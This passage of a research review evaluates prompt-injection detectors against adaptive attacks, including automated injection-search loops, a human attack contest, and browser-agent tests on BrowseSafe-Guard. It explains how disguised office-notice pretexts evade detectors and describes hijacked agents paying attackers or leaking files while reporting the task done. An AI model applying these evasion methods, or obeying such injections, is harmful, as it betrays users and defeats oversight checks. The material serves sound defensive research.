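- an LLM judge, running on the same OpenAI model as the application, that read both messages
- a longer system prompt that spelled out what the model must not do

The last level combined all three. Pfister and colleagues do not describe any of these defences as Lakera Guard, and they put more work into the system prompt than into the judge. The results are therefore not a test of the commercial product, even though attacks from the game have helped train it.

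Their main measure of security is the attacker failure rate:

AFR = (1/n) × Σ Bᵢ

Here n is the number of sessions, each being one player's attempts at one level, and Bᵢ is 1 if every attack in session i failed and 0 if any succeeded. If a player gets the password on the twentieth prompt, only 5% of the attempts succeeded, but the session counts as a complete failure of the defence. Scoring by session is closer to what a developer needs to know, since an attacker usually has to succeed only once.

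Everyone who reached the combined level had already beaten each of the three defences separately, but only 2.9% beat the combination in the general chatbot, 6.3% in the summarizer and 6.4% in the restricted chatbot. The defences worked well together because they caught different attacks. When the researchers resubmitted the last prompt of each session to all three, only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by every one.

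These failure rates probably overstate the protection against a motivated attacker, because sessions in which a player got bored and left count as successes for the defence. Even if each attacker has only a 2.9% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of a hundred independent attackers gets through, and that attacker can share the method.

Pfister and colleagues also tried locking players out after a set number of flagged prompts. With the combined defence and a limit of three, lockouts stopped 75% of the attacks that all the separate checks had missed, because the players had triggered the checks while developing those attacks. Lockouts would do much less against someone who develops an attack on a private account and then sends the victim a single email.

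### The cost to legitimate users

Pfister and colleagues measured the effect on harmless use by the session completion rate, the share of user sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. They used 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and 60 harmless prompts they wrote to provoke false alarms. For most of the defences, the rate differed greatly between the two sets, so a developer needs prompts from the actual application to estimate how often a defence would block harmless sessions.

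A low false positive rate also looks worse when counted by session. Lakera Guard's lowest rate in Li and Liu's tests was 0.82%, on PINT. If each message carried that risk independently, about 15% of harmless 20-message conversations would contain at least one false alarm.

The defensive system prompts made the model's answers shorter and changed their content even when the model did not refuse. A separate detector like Lakera Guard avoids this problem because the protected model receives an unchanged prompt whenever the detector lets the text through.

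To choose a defence, the researchers combine security Q and user utility R in one score:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1 according to how much user convenience matters. For some values of λ, the best rule for combining the three defences was stricter than blocking only when all three triggered, but more lenient than blocking whenever any one did.

### Check Point's acquisition

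The Israeli security company Check Point (2025) announced on 16 September 2025 that it had agreed to buy Lakera. Techzine reported that Lakera would become the basis of Check Point's new AI security research centre and that its technology would be used in the company's Infinity platform. An article in the Indian trade press, *Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world’s AI transformation*, later reported that the purchase was complete.

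Li and Liu's results predate the sale by about a year. Because Lakera hosts the detector, other researchers can't download the version Li and Liu tested and repeat the experiment, as they still can with the first Prompt Guard. The 2024 figures may understate or overstate how well the service that Check Point now sells performs.

### What the lack of published attacks means

The absence of published attacks on Lakera Guard is weak evidence of its strength, because there is little sign that many skilled people have tried to beat it and would have reported success. Mindgard's study tested six detectors but not Lakera Guard, and Nasr and colleagues did not attack it either. Researchers have practical reasons to prefer open detectors, which are free to query and stay the same long enough for others to check the result.

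Suppose there was a 10% chance that anyone would run a serious adaptive test and publish it, and that such a test would always beat a weak detector and never a strong one. The chance of seeing no published attack would then be 90% for a weak detector and 100% for a strong one. Someone who initially gave the detector a 50% chance of being strong should raise that only to about 53% after seeing no published attack.

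The lack of published results is not evidence that Lakera Guard is weak either. There is reason for caution, because attackers got past Azure Prompt Shield even though it was also closed and returned only a label. But that is an inference from a different detector, and it doesn't provide an attack success rate for Lakera Guard.

A vendor's terms can also forbid customers to publish test results. It is unclear whether Lakera's terms do this. In its documentation, Lakera lists public datasets that customers can use for testing and asks anyone who wants a formal evaluation to get in touch, but it neither permits nor forbids publishing the results. Several of the datasets are old collections of jailbreaks, a kind of public benchmark that Lakera considers uninformative. Customers who want to know how well the detector withstands an adaptive attacker would have to commission a separate test.

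## Automated search and a human contest against Protect AI, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Model Armor

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported adaptive attacks on twelve defences, four of which were detectors: Protect AI v2, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. They used an automated search and a contest for human attackers, and their figures are end-to-end success rates. Nobody appears to have published this kind of test for Lakera Guard.

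Nasr and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, so some of them worked for Google, which sells Model Armor.

### The scenarios and the search loop

Each scenario in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces pairs a user's task, such as finding out who is attending a meeting, with an attacker's task, such as sending an email to an outside address. The attacker can write only in certain places in the data the agent reads. Nasr and colleagues took 80 scenarios from the Slack, Travel and Workspace parts of the benchmark and left out Banking, which they considered less realistic.

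For each scenario, a program repeated the following steps:

1. It picked some earlier injections from a database, including both strong and random ones.
2. A language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) read those injections with their scores and proposed new versions.
3. The program planted each new injection in the simulated data and ran the agent with the detector switched on.
4. A second language model, the critic, read the outcome and rated the injection from 1 to 10.
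5. The program stored the result and began again.

The critic's rating lets the program favour an injection that nearly worked over one that had no effect on the agent. This matters because most early attempts fail. If the program recorded only success or failure, it could not rank the failed injections, and the search would amount to guessing until something worked.

The program also had to avoid filling its database with near copies of one good injection, so it sorted the injections into a grid by length and diversity and kept only the best one in each cell. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler method and doubt that the choice makes much difference.

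The search received the detector's confidence score and flag, along with the agent's output, but did not use the detector's weights. Unlike Eve, it could therefore distinguish injections that failed at the detector from those that failed at the agent.

The search stopped after 800 queries per scenario and usually made little progress after the first 100 to 200. A scenario counted as a success once any injection worked, so the success rate does not measure how reliably that injection would work if an attacker sent it once to a victim.

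### Results on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini

The static attack in the table is AgentDojo's "important instructions" template. The median query count covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Protected model | Detector | Utility | Static success | Search success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Protect AI v2 | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
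| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt Guard 2 | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 72.2% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Protect AI v2 | 42.3% | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Prompt Guard 2 | 77.3% | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 53.6% | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Model Armor | 60.8% | 0% | 56% | 76 |

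On Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the detectors reduced the search's success rate by ten percentage points or less. The gap between 90% and 94% is about three scenarios out of 80, and Nasr and colleagues report high variance between runs, so these results don't show which of the three is strongest. PIGuard clearly did better, preventing 29% of the attacks that succeeded against the undefended model. It also blocked every static attack, so it would have looked perfect in a test that used only static attacks.

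The static results for GPT-5 Mini show how little a developer can learn from such a test. The template never worked on this model, even without a detector, so a vendor that used it to test a detector there would have measured an attack success rate of zero whatever the detector did.

The detectors made successful attacks take longer to find, but not by much. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median rose from 13 queries to between 21 and 46. These medians understate the extra work because they leave out the scenarios the search never solved. With PIGuard in front of GPT-5 Mini, the search failed in just over half the scenarios, so including them would raise the median from 82 queries to above 800.

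Nasr and colleagues also tested two models with 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and a version that Meta's researchers had trained to resist injections. With Protect AI, the search succeeded in 94% of scenarios on both models. With Prompt Guard 2, it succeeded in 99% on Llama 3.3 and 95% on the trained version. The rates were 61% and 64% with PIGuard, and 82% on both with Model Armor.

### The cost in completed tasks

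Nasr and colleagues measured utility on all of AgentDojo's user tasks, not just those in the 80 scenarios. Their percentages correspond to a total of 97 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 72 of them without a detector, 70 with Prompt Guard 2, 57 with Model Armor, and 38 with either Protect AI or PIGuard.

The losses come from false alarms. When a detector flags text an agent has retrieved, AgentDojo removes it, and the agent may then lack an address, date or instruction it needs. An agent often reads many texts for one task, so false alarms add up, as they do over a long conversation.

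PIGuard's loss is surprising because its makers designed it to avoid false alarms. On their NotInject sentences, it raised less than a third as many false alarms as Protect AI v2. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the same number of tasks with either detector. A low false positive rate on isolated sentences evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will remain useful.

Prompt Guard 2, by contrast, left utility almost unchanged but let through most of the static attacks. Their success rate fell only from 30% to 26%, a relative reduction of 13%. In Meta's own AgentDojo test, Prompt Guard 2 had reduced the success of the same kind of template by 57%, also with almost no loss of utility.

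A later test supports the findings of Nasr and colleagues. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Prompt Guard 2 reduced the template's success by about 8% on GPT-4o-mini and 17% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Meta used recorded conversations and counted a flag at any point as prevention, whereas a detector protecting a live agent has to flag the injection before the agent acts on it. This may explain some of the difference from Meta's results. Meta may also have used a lower threshold.

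Model Armor did poorly on both measures with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent completed 15 fewer tasks, and the success rate of static attacks fell by only two points. Model Armor did somewhat better against the automated search, particularly on GPT-5 Mini, where the attack success rate fell from 75% to 56%. These results apply to the filter Google offered in 2025, before it introduced versions 3 and 4.

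### Why plausible requests pass the detectors

The search covered many approaches, including encodings, misspellings, other languages and imitation system logs, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. Most of the successful examples they publish for the detectors are plain office notices that present the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's request, such as keeping a record or sending a confirmation.

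This pretext gives the agent a reason to act, because the step appears to be part of what the user wants. It also removes most of what the detectors learned to recognize, since the text does not tell the agent to ignore anyone. Even a person could not reliably tell a false notice from a genuine one without knowing the user's request or the company's real procedures.

Injected text can sometimes work without containing any instructions. Ma and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill stored in a file where the attacker has planted text. PIGuard removed nearly all of the static injection. The adaptive version looked like an ordinary invoice with the attacker's account as the payee, and PIGuard let it through unchanged. The agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

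Such attacks work best when the user leaves the details to the document. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a list, for example, an attacker only has to add an item. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified and tested PIGuard in front of GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had named the action and all its details, 31.1% when some details came from the document, and 54.2% when the document determined the action itself. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but it fits the explanation.

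### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, participants wrote text for one AgentDojo scenario, submitted it and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was in place. A successful submission earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens the participant had used, and the shortest successful text in each challenge won $200.

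Nasr and colleagues ran each scenario with and without the defence. They report separate results for only two of the four detectors, the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector. The table shows the share of submissions that succeeded.

| Detector | Protected model | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Command A Reasoning | 5.4% | 12.0% |
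| Prompt Guard 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Grok 4 | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5, variant not given | 3.3% | 3.9% |
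| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Protect AI | GPT-5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Protect AI | GPT-5, medium effort | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In nine of the twelve comparisons, submissions succeeded more often with the detector than without it. The two columns contain different texts, possibly from different people, so this doesn't show that detectors help attackers. Suppose a participant needs 40 attempts to find a text that works without a detector, for a success rate of 2.5%. She then submits that text to the defended version, where it works the first time, and follows it with nine shorter versions to compete for the prize. If four of those work, her success rate with the detector is 50%.

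Less skilled participants could have the same effect by giving up before they reached the defended version. Nasr and colleagues warn that beginners and people who submit the same text repeatedly can lower an average. The contest's results for spotlighting support this kind of explanation. Spotlighting only marks untrusted text, yet on Gemini 2.5 Flash the success rate was 43.7% with it and 28.8% without it. To measure a detector's effect, the organizers would have had to run the same submissions with and without it or assign participants at random.

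The contest is better evidence of whether anyone could succeed. The researchers compared the contest with the automated search on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence, some of which used defences other than detectors. For each combination, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual succeeded in 75%, but the search beat the other two people who attempted all 29.

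The comparison between 100% and 69% favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on a scenario while the search had a single run. The claim that participants beat every challenge is also hard to reconcile with the 0.0% rates for GPT-5. There may have been a few successes among thousands of failures, since a rate below 0.05% would round to zero. The two results may also use different standards. Scoring in the contest required the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, whereas the main results require only the attacker's.

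### How much the attacker was told

Ma and colleagues tested whether their search program needed a detector's confidence scores, which real attackers seldom receive. The program normally received only the number of times each injection succeeded, and against PIGuard in front of GPT-4o-mini it succeeded in 28.0% of cases. When they also gave it PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell to 23.4%.

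Ma and colleagues explain that once the program received feedback that PIGuard was blocking its texts, it revised them mainly to evade the detector, and the agent became less likely to follow the injections. Their result shows that an attacker can beat PIGuard without seeing its scores. The drop was 18 of 389 cases in a single run, and the program revised each injection only six times, so the result does not establish that extra feedback generally hurts the attacker. A search with hundreds of attempts might use the same feedback better.

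Ma and colleagues also suggest that Nasr and colleagues' search used feedback from human experts. But Nasr and colleagues say it ran without human guidance, so human help is unlikely to explain its higher success.

The 90% attack success rates against detectors in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro still do not estimate the risk in ordinary use, because the attackers had many attempts and detailed feedback. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) say the same of the rates in *AutoPI*, which they measured under similarly generous conditions. They defend those conditions because they reveal weaknesses that remain after a model has learned to resist common attacks, but they note that real attackers rarely know the target system well and risk discovery with every failure.

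### Excluded tasks and thresholds

Nasr and colleagues excluded some of the attacker's tasks from the results for Protect AI, but not for the other detectors. In these tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to send out a secret, but the detector mistook the secret for an attack and removed it, so the agent had nothing to send. They do not say how many tasks they excluded. If they excluded eight of the 80 scenarios, a 90% success rate on the other 72 would be about 81% of all 80.

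The exclusion makes sense for a study of whether attackers can get text past the detector. A customer might prefer to count the excluded tasks as prevented thefts, even though the detector stopped them by accident and would also have kept the data from legitimate users. The exclusion could also help explain why the search appeared to do better on GPT-5 Mini with Protect AI (81%) than without a detector (75%).

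A larger problem for comparing the detectors is that Nasr and colleagues did not tune their thresholds. Protect AI and PIGuard each ran at a setting that stopped an agent from completing nearly half the tasks it could otherwise do, which few companies would accept. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors' small signs of robustness would remain at a threshold high enough to be practical. A developer using Prompt Guard 2 could instead lower the threshold, accepting more false alarms for more protection.

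The search results therefore reflect each detector's settings as much as the detector itself. PIGuard's advantage over Prompt Guard 2 might shrink or disappear if the agent could complete the same number of tasks with either detector. A fairer test would first set the thresholds to give equal utility, then run a new search against each detector.

### The weaker results on GPT-5 Mini

Nasr and colleagues' general claim of success rates above 90% does not hold for GPT-5 Mini, where the search solved 75% of the scenarios without a detector and 49% with PIGuard. They believe a larger budget, such as several parallel searches per scenario, would produce a high success rate on this model too. That is plausible given the variance between runs, but they did not test it.

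Most of the improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro came from GPT-5 Mini itself. PIGuard reduced the search's success by similar proportions on both models, 29% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35% on GPT-5 Mini. Model Armor's effect varied more, with a 10% reduction on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% on GPT-5 Mini. Prompt Guard 2 made no difference on GPT-5 Mini.

Even the lower rates may underestimate what an attacker could achieve. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which a general adaptive attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts, but succeeded in 64% when restricted to a single technique. A broad search can evidently miss a weakness that a narrower one finds, so the scenarios PIGuard protected may not have been safe.

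Nasr and colleagues also claim that their attacks got past combinations of detectors, but they give no success rates for these. They conclude that detectors are worth using against unsophisticated attackers as one part of a larger defence.

### Adaptive tests on newer models

Ma and colleagues came closest to repeating these tests on models from 2026. They tested all four detectors except Model Armor, using AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel parts. Each cell of the table gives the adaptive attack's success rate, followed in parentheses by utility without an attack.

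| Protected model | No detector | Protect AI v2 | PIGuard | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% (66.7%) | 15.4% (47.4%) | 28.0% (43.9%) | 49.4% (63.2%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% (70.2%) | 1.3% (50.9%) | 0.8% (47.4%) | 1.0% (68.4%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% (77.2%) | 2.8% (50.9%) | 5.1% (47.4%) | 5.1% (84.2%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% (89.5%) | 7.2% (47.4%) | 10.5% (45.6%) | 16.5% (89.5%) |

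These rates are much lower than those Nasr and colleagues reported, but they don't show that the detectors improved. Ma and colleagues gave their program six revisions instead of 800 queries, required one injection to work across different user requests, and told the program nothing about the agent or the detector. They also didn't let it reuse a known attack unchanged, which is why the static template sometimes did better. For example, the template succeeded in 22.6% of cases on DeepSeek-v4-Flash without a detector.

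The utility results agree closely with the earlier ones. Protect AI and PIGuard again reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half, while Prompt Guard 2 had little effect on task completion and usually stopped few attacks. On Claude Haiku 4.5, attacks succeeded in only seven of 389 cases without a detector. PIGuard reduced that to three, but the agent completed 27 user tasks instead of 40.

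The losses were even greater on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. With Protect AI's detector, GPT-4o-mini completed one out of 60 tasks (1.7%), compared with 46.7% without it. With PIGuard, it completed 25%.

Protect AI appears to have outperformed PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the reverse of what Nasr and colleagues found on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The whole difference comes from the Banking tasks, which Nasr and colleagues left out, so the choice of tasks can decide which detector looks better. On the Banking tasks, PIGuard let through 81 successful attacks and Protect AI 32. On the Slack and Travel tasks combined, each let through 28 out of 245.

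PIGuard may also reduce the number of successful attacks without blocking many kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite the ASPIRE study, which counted each distinct combination of harm, attack method and environment as a vulnerability. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate more than two other defences did, but it eliminated only 12.5% of these vulnerabilities. None of the three defences reduced the number of attack methods that worked at least once.

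Newer protected models are harder to attack, but injections can still succeed. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that less than 1% of attacks carried over from a public human contest work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their own attacker, a group of language-model agents that share notes as they search, still found injections that worked on every model tested. More capable attacking models were considerably more successful.

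Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, three of whom also co-wrote the 2025 study, switched off the defences outside the Gemini models, so their results provide no evidence about Model Armor. They also point out that most adaptive attacks are hard to repeat on new models because researchers withhold their code or attacking models to prevent misuse.

### Responses from the detectors' makers

Nasr and colleagues explained the contest's purpose and scope to the companies whose models they used in it. Their paper includes no response from Google, Meta or Palo Alto Networks to the detector results. Palo Alto Networks already owned Protect AI when the paper appeared. Google introduced two new versions of Model Armor's injection filter in 2026, but the timing alone doesn't show that Google was responding to these attacks.

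Meta has published a framework, the Agents Rule of Two, that restricts which powers an agent may combine, such as access to private data and tools it can use on its own, so that a successful injection does less damage. Because the framework does not depend on detecting injections, it addresses the weakness that Nasr and colleagues exposed, although Meta may not have written it as a reply.

In January 2026, Washington University in St. Louis, where researchers developed PIGuard, reported that Mozilla AI had ranked the detector first among the open models in a large test. The best detector in a comparison can still fail against a determined attacker, so the ranking is consistent with the 71% success rate.

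Two of PIGuard's makers, Chaowei Xiao and Ning Zhang, later co-authored *AutoDojo*, which reports that PIGuard blocked every static attack on GPT-4o-mini but that attacks found by automated search succeeded 28% of the time. They and their colleagues see only limited value in retraining PIGuard, because an attacker could repeat the search.

Ma and colleagues favour defences that check where the details of an agent's actions came from, so that an account number found in an untrusted document can't determine who gets paid. They developed one of these defences, ROPE, which gives them a reason to prefer it. On GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks had a success rate of 4.4% against ROPE and 28.0% against PIGuard. Utility was 59.6% with ROPE and 43.9% with PIGuard.

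## A browser agent attacked with and without BrowseSafe-Guard

In *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked one browser agent on the same 1,024 tasks with and without a detector to measure how much the detector delays an attacker. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each task. The measurement included failed searches, unlike Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo query counts.

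The researchers work at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that reads pages and acts on them for the user. The researchers also built the detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, so they had no obvious reason to make it look weak.

### Training on matching pages

The researchers trained the detector on a collection of web pages, also called BrowseSafe++. It contains 38,675 pairs, each with one page that has an injection and the same page without it. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a real website that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The other injections came from an earlier synthetic collection that Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) published in *BrowseSafe* along with Perplexity's previous detector.

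EchoGram exploited differences between the sources of harmless and malicious training data. Pairing two copies of the same page addresses this weakness, because the copies share their topic, layout and ordinary instructions, such as button labels, and differ only in the injection.

BrowseSafe-Guard consists of a text detector and a screenshot detector, both fine-tuned from an 800-million-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. For the text detector, which is the one in the adaptive test, training minimizes this loss:

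L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ log(1 + e^(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)))

Here x⁺ is the page with the injection, x⁻ is its clean copy, and f is the detector's raw score. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard training loss for two-label classification. The BCE terms reward the detector for labelling each page correctly. The last term, with λ = 0.75 and m = 0.5, penalizes the detector unless the attacked page scores clearly higher than its clean copy. This term adds about 0.64 to the loss if the two pages score 1.0 and 0.8, but less than 0.01 if they score 3 and −2.

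In use, the detector scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest window score as the page's score. The adaptive test used pages converted to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. On Markdown test pages, the detector had an F1 score of 93.26% and a false positive rate of 7.40%, which imply that it caught about 94% of the attacks. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model the researchers tried as an LLM judge, had an F1 score of 91.30% and a false positive rate of 15.10%.

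These results may overstate detection performance. Pages from real websites entered the collection only if Perplexity's existing classifier had flagged them or they matched one of 25 text patterns, so attacks that neither method caught are missing.

A separate detector can help even when the protected model can recognize injections itself. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models both as detectors and as agents. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when asked only to classify it.

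The earlier detector's weights are available under the MIT licence, according to its model card, Perplexity's *BrowseSafe*. But Chen and colleagues give no download link or licence for BrowseSafe-Guard.

### The attack loop

The protected model was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. It worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a workspace with files, email, messages and invented private data. For each task, a program ran these steps:

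1. It inserted an injection into a web page, starting with the original one from the collection.
2. BrowseSafe-Guard read the page before the agent did. If it flagged the page, the system replaced the whole page with a notice saying so, and the agent continued with the user's task.
3. A verifier checked the agent's answer and the state of the sandbox to see whether the attacker had achieved the goal.
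4. If the attack had failed, a language model diagnosed the failure and another model's rewrite became the next attempt. The program then reset the sandbox.

The attacker could change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. As feedback, the attacker received the agent's answers and actions, and the parts of the goal that were still unmet. Chen and colleagues don't mention giving the attacker the detector's scores.

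The runs with and without the detector used the same tasks, verifiers and search procedure. The human contest described by Nasr and colleagues lacked this control.

### Success after one, eight and 64 attempts

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of the pages that contained the original injections, an evasion rate of 5.47%. The table shows the results when the attacker could revise the injections.

| Measure | No detector | BrowseSafe-Guard | Relative change |
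|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success at the first attempt | 4.00% | 1.37% | −66% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% | −24% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% | −10% |
| Success within 64 attempts on goals that change application state | 82.13% | 66.67% | −19% |
| Mean attempts, counting failures as 64 | 9.73 | 16.98 | +75% |
| Utility on clean pages | 97.85% | 91.21% | −7% |

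The detector stopped two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded on the first attempt, but only a tenth of those that would have succeeded within 64 attempts. An attacker who made 64 attempts against the guarded agent was more likely to succeed than one who made eight against the unguarded agent.

Even on the first attempt, the detector prevented fewer attacks than its blocking rate suggests. The original injections succeeded on 41 tasks without the detector and 14 with it. If the detector had caught effective and ineffective injections equally often, only about two of the 41 attacks would still have succeeded. The detector may have been worse at catching the injections that worked. In some of the 14 cases, blocking the page may itself have achieved the attacker's goal.

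Most of the rise in mean attempts comes from counting each failed task as 64 attempts. The search failed on 66 tasks without the detector and 162 with it. On the tasks it solved, the published figures imply a mean of about six attempts without the detector and eight with it. The detector therefore added few attempts on most tasks, but on roughly one in ten it stopped the search from succeeding within 64 attempts. The true mean must be higher than 16.98, because the unsolved tasks would have taken more than 64 attempts, if the search could solve them at all.

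The search against the guarded agent solved 618 tasks within eight attempts, another 95 by the sixteenth and another 149 by the sixty-fourth. Some tasks were evidently much harder than others, because if every attempt on every task had the same chance of success, the rate over the first eight attempts would imply more than 99.9% success after 64. But the search was still finding new attacks in the later attempts, so a larger budget would probably have raised the 84.18% success rate.

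Without such measurements, estimates of a detector's value against repeated attacks depend heavily on assumptions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulated attacks on a defence built around a detector. Attackers succeeded within ten attempts 86.5% of the time if the detector caught a constant 60% of attacks, and 99.8% of the time under an earlier assumption that detection would erode.

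### Blocked pages, changed files and lost tasks

Of the 862 successful attacks on the guarded agent, 848 used pages that the detector let through. The other 14 succeeded even though the detector blocked the page. Some of these were meant to disrupt the user's task. If an attacker wants the agent to give no summary of a page, the detector can cause that by replacing the page with a notice.

Someone could exploit this by posting an obvious injection in the comments on a rival's product page, so that guarded agents refuse to read the page. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but disruption is the goal of about a third of the injections in their collection.

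BrowseSafe-Guard also flagged 71 of the 1,024 clean pages, and the agent completed 934 legitimate tasks instead of 1,002, so nearly every false alarm seems to have prevented a task from being completed. A higher threshold would cut the false positive rate on Markdown pages to 0.88%, but judging by the published scores, the detector would then catch only about 84% of the test attacks. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the adaptive attack at that threshold.

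The detector helped more on goals that required changing application state, such as files or messages, than on goals that concerned only the agent's answer, where it reduced attack success from 98.00% to 91.29%. The state results are also stronger evidence, because the verifier checked the sandbox directly, whereas a language model judged the answers.

In 182 of the 194 successful state-changing attacks on the guarded agent, the agent also completed the user's task. A user who received the expected answer would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

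### What the extra attempts cost an attacker

An attacker who can practise in private pays only for the additional attempts. If each attempt cost ten cents in fees for the attacking models, the mean cost per task would rise from about $0.97 to $1.70, which would not deter someone trying to steal a password. The delay would also matter little, because a program does the work.

Open weights make it especially easy to practice attacks in private. Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa downloaded Perplexity's earlier detector and tested it over a weekend on rented hardware (*Red Teaming BrowseSafe*, 2025). They work for Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems. They got 36% of their attempts past the detector using encodings and other standard disguises. This figure measures only evasion of the detector, because they did not connect it to an agent. The same detector had missed about 16% of the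 attacks in Perplexity's own test.

If attackers can't download a detector, they have to practise through a product that uses it, where the operator may notice them. Forcing them to make extra attempts then helps the defender more, provided that failed attempts have consequences. In the experiment, failed attempts had no consequences, because the program reset the sandbox and tried again. If the first flag had ended the search, the attacker would have had only one attempt on 968 of the 1,024 tasks.

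A company could move towards that result by suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger the detector, much as Pfister and colleagues locked out players of Gandalf. It could also warn all its users about a website after the detector flags it for one of them. Attackers can open new accounts and register new web addresses, but doing so costs more than revising the text again. The false positive rate limits how strict these policies can be. If the company acted on a single flag and its detector flagged 7% of harmless pages, users would soon be cut off from many legitimate sites.

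Attackers who can't practise would succeed only at the first-attempt rate, which was already low without the detector. Those who can practise may still succeed less than 84.18% of the time against a real victim. The researchers counted a task as solved after one success and do not report rerunning the successful injection to test its reliability. Their search also used the exact page and user task, whereas someone posting in a forum can only guess what visitors will ask their agents to do.

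Fixed limits on what an agent can do don't weaken when an attacker retries. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that researchers at Zenity Labs extracted Comet's system prompt, then wrote an injection that imitated its internal format and made the agent open files on the user's computer and send out their contents. Perplexity responded with code that blocks Comet from accessing local file addresses. Rewording the injection can't undo that block, but an attacker could look for a flaw in it or pursue a different goal.

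### One protected model and one search method

Flash-Lite was among the easier agents to attack. Without a detector, the same kind of search succeeded on 65.23% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5. Replacing Flash-Lite with Sonnet 5 would therefore have reduced attack success far more than adding BrowseSafe-Guard did, though probably at a higher price per task. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the detector adds more or less protection to a model that already resists more attacks.

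They also used only one search method. A program that received the detector's scores, or worked on evading the detector separately, might have needed fewer attempts. A more capable attacking model might also have done better, as Kurakin and colleagues found in their attacks on undefended models. But the detector might have performed better on HTML pages. Its false positive rate on ordinary test pages was 1.35% with HTML and 7.40% with Markdown.

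The difference between 93.55% and 84.18% is too large to be due to chance in which tasks the researchers sampled. But they do not report repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the result would vary if the same search were run again.

### Perplexity's conclusions

Perplexity's own researchers ran the attack, so the company had no outside report to respond to. They conclude that BrowseSafe-Guard slows an adaptive attacker but does not stop one. They do not report retraining the detector on the attacks that got past it, or say whether Comet uses the detector.

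Chen and colleagues recorded when each real-world injection in the collection appeared, so a developer could train a detector on attacks up to a chosen date and test it on later ones. The number of distinct combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal rose from 481 at the end of 2025 to 614 by September 2026.

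## EchoLeak and later attacks on deployed assistants

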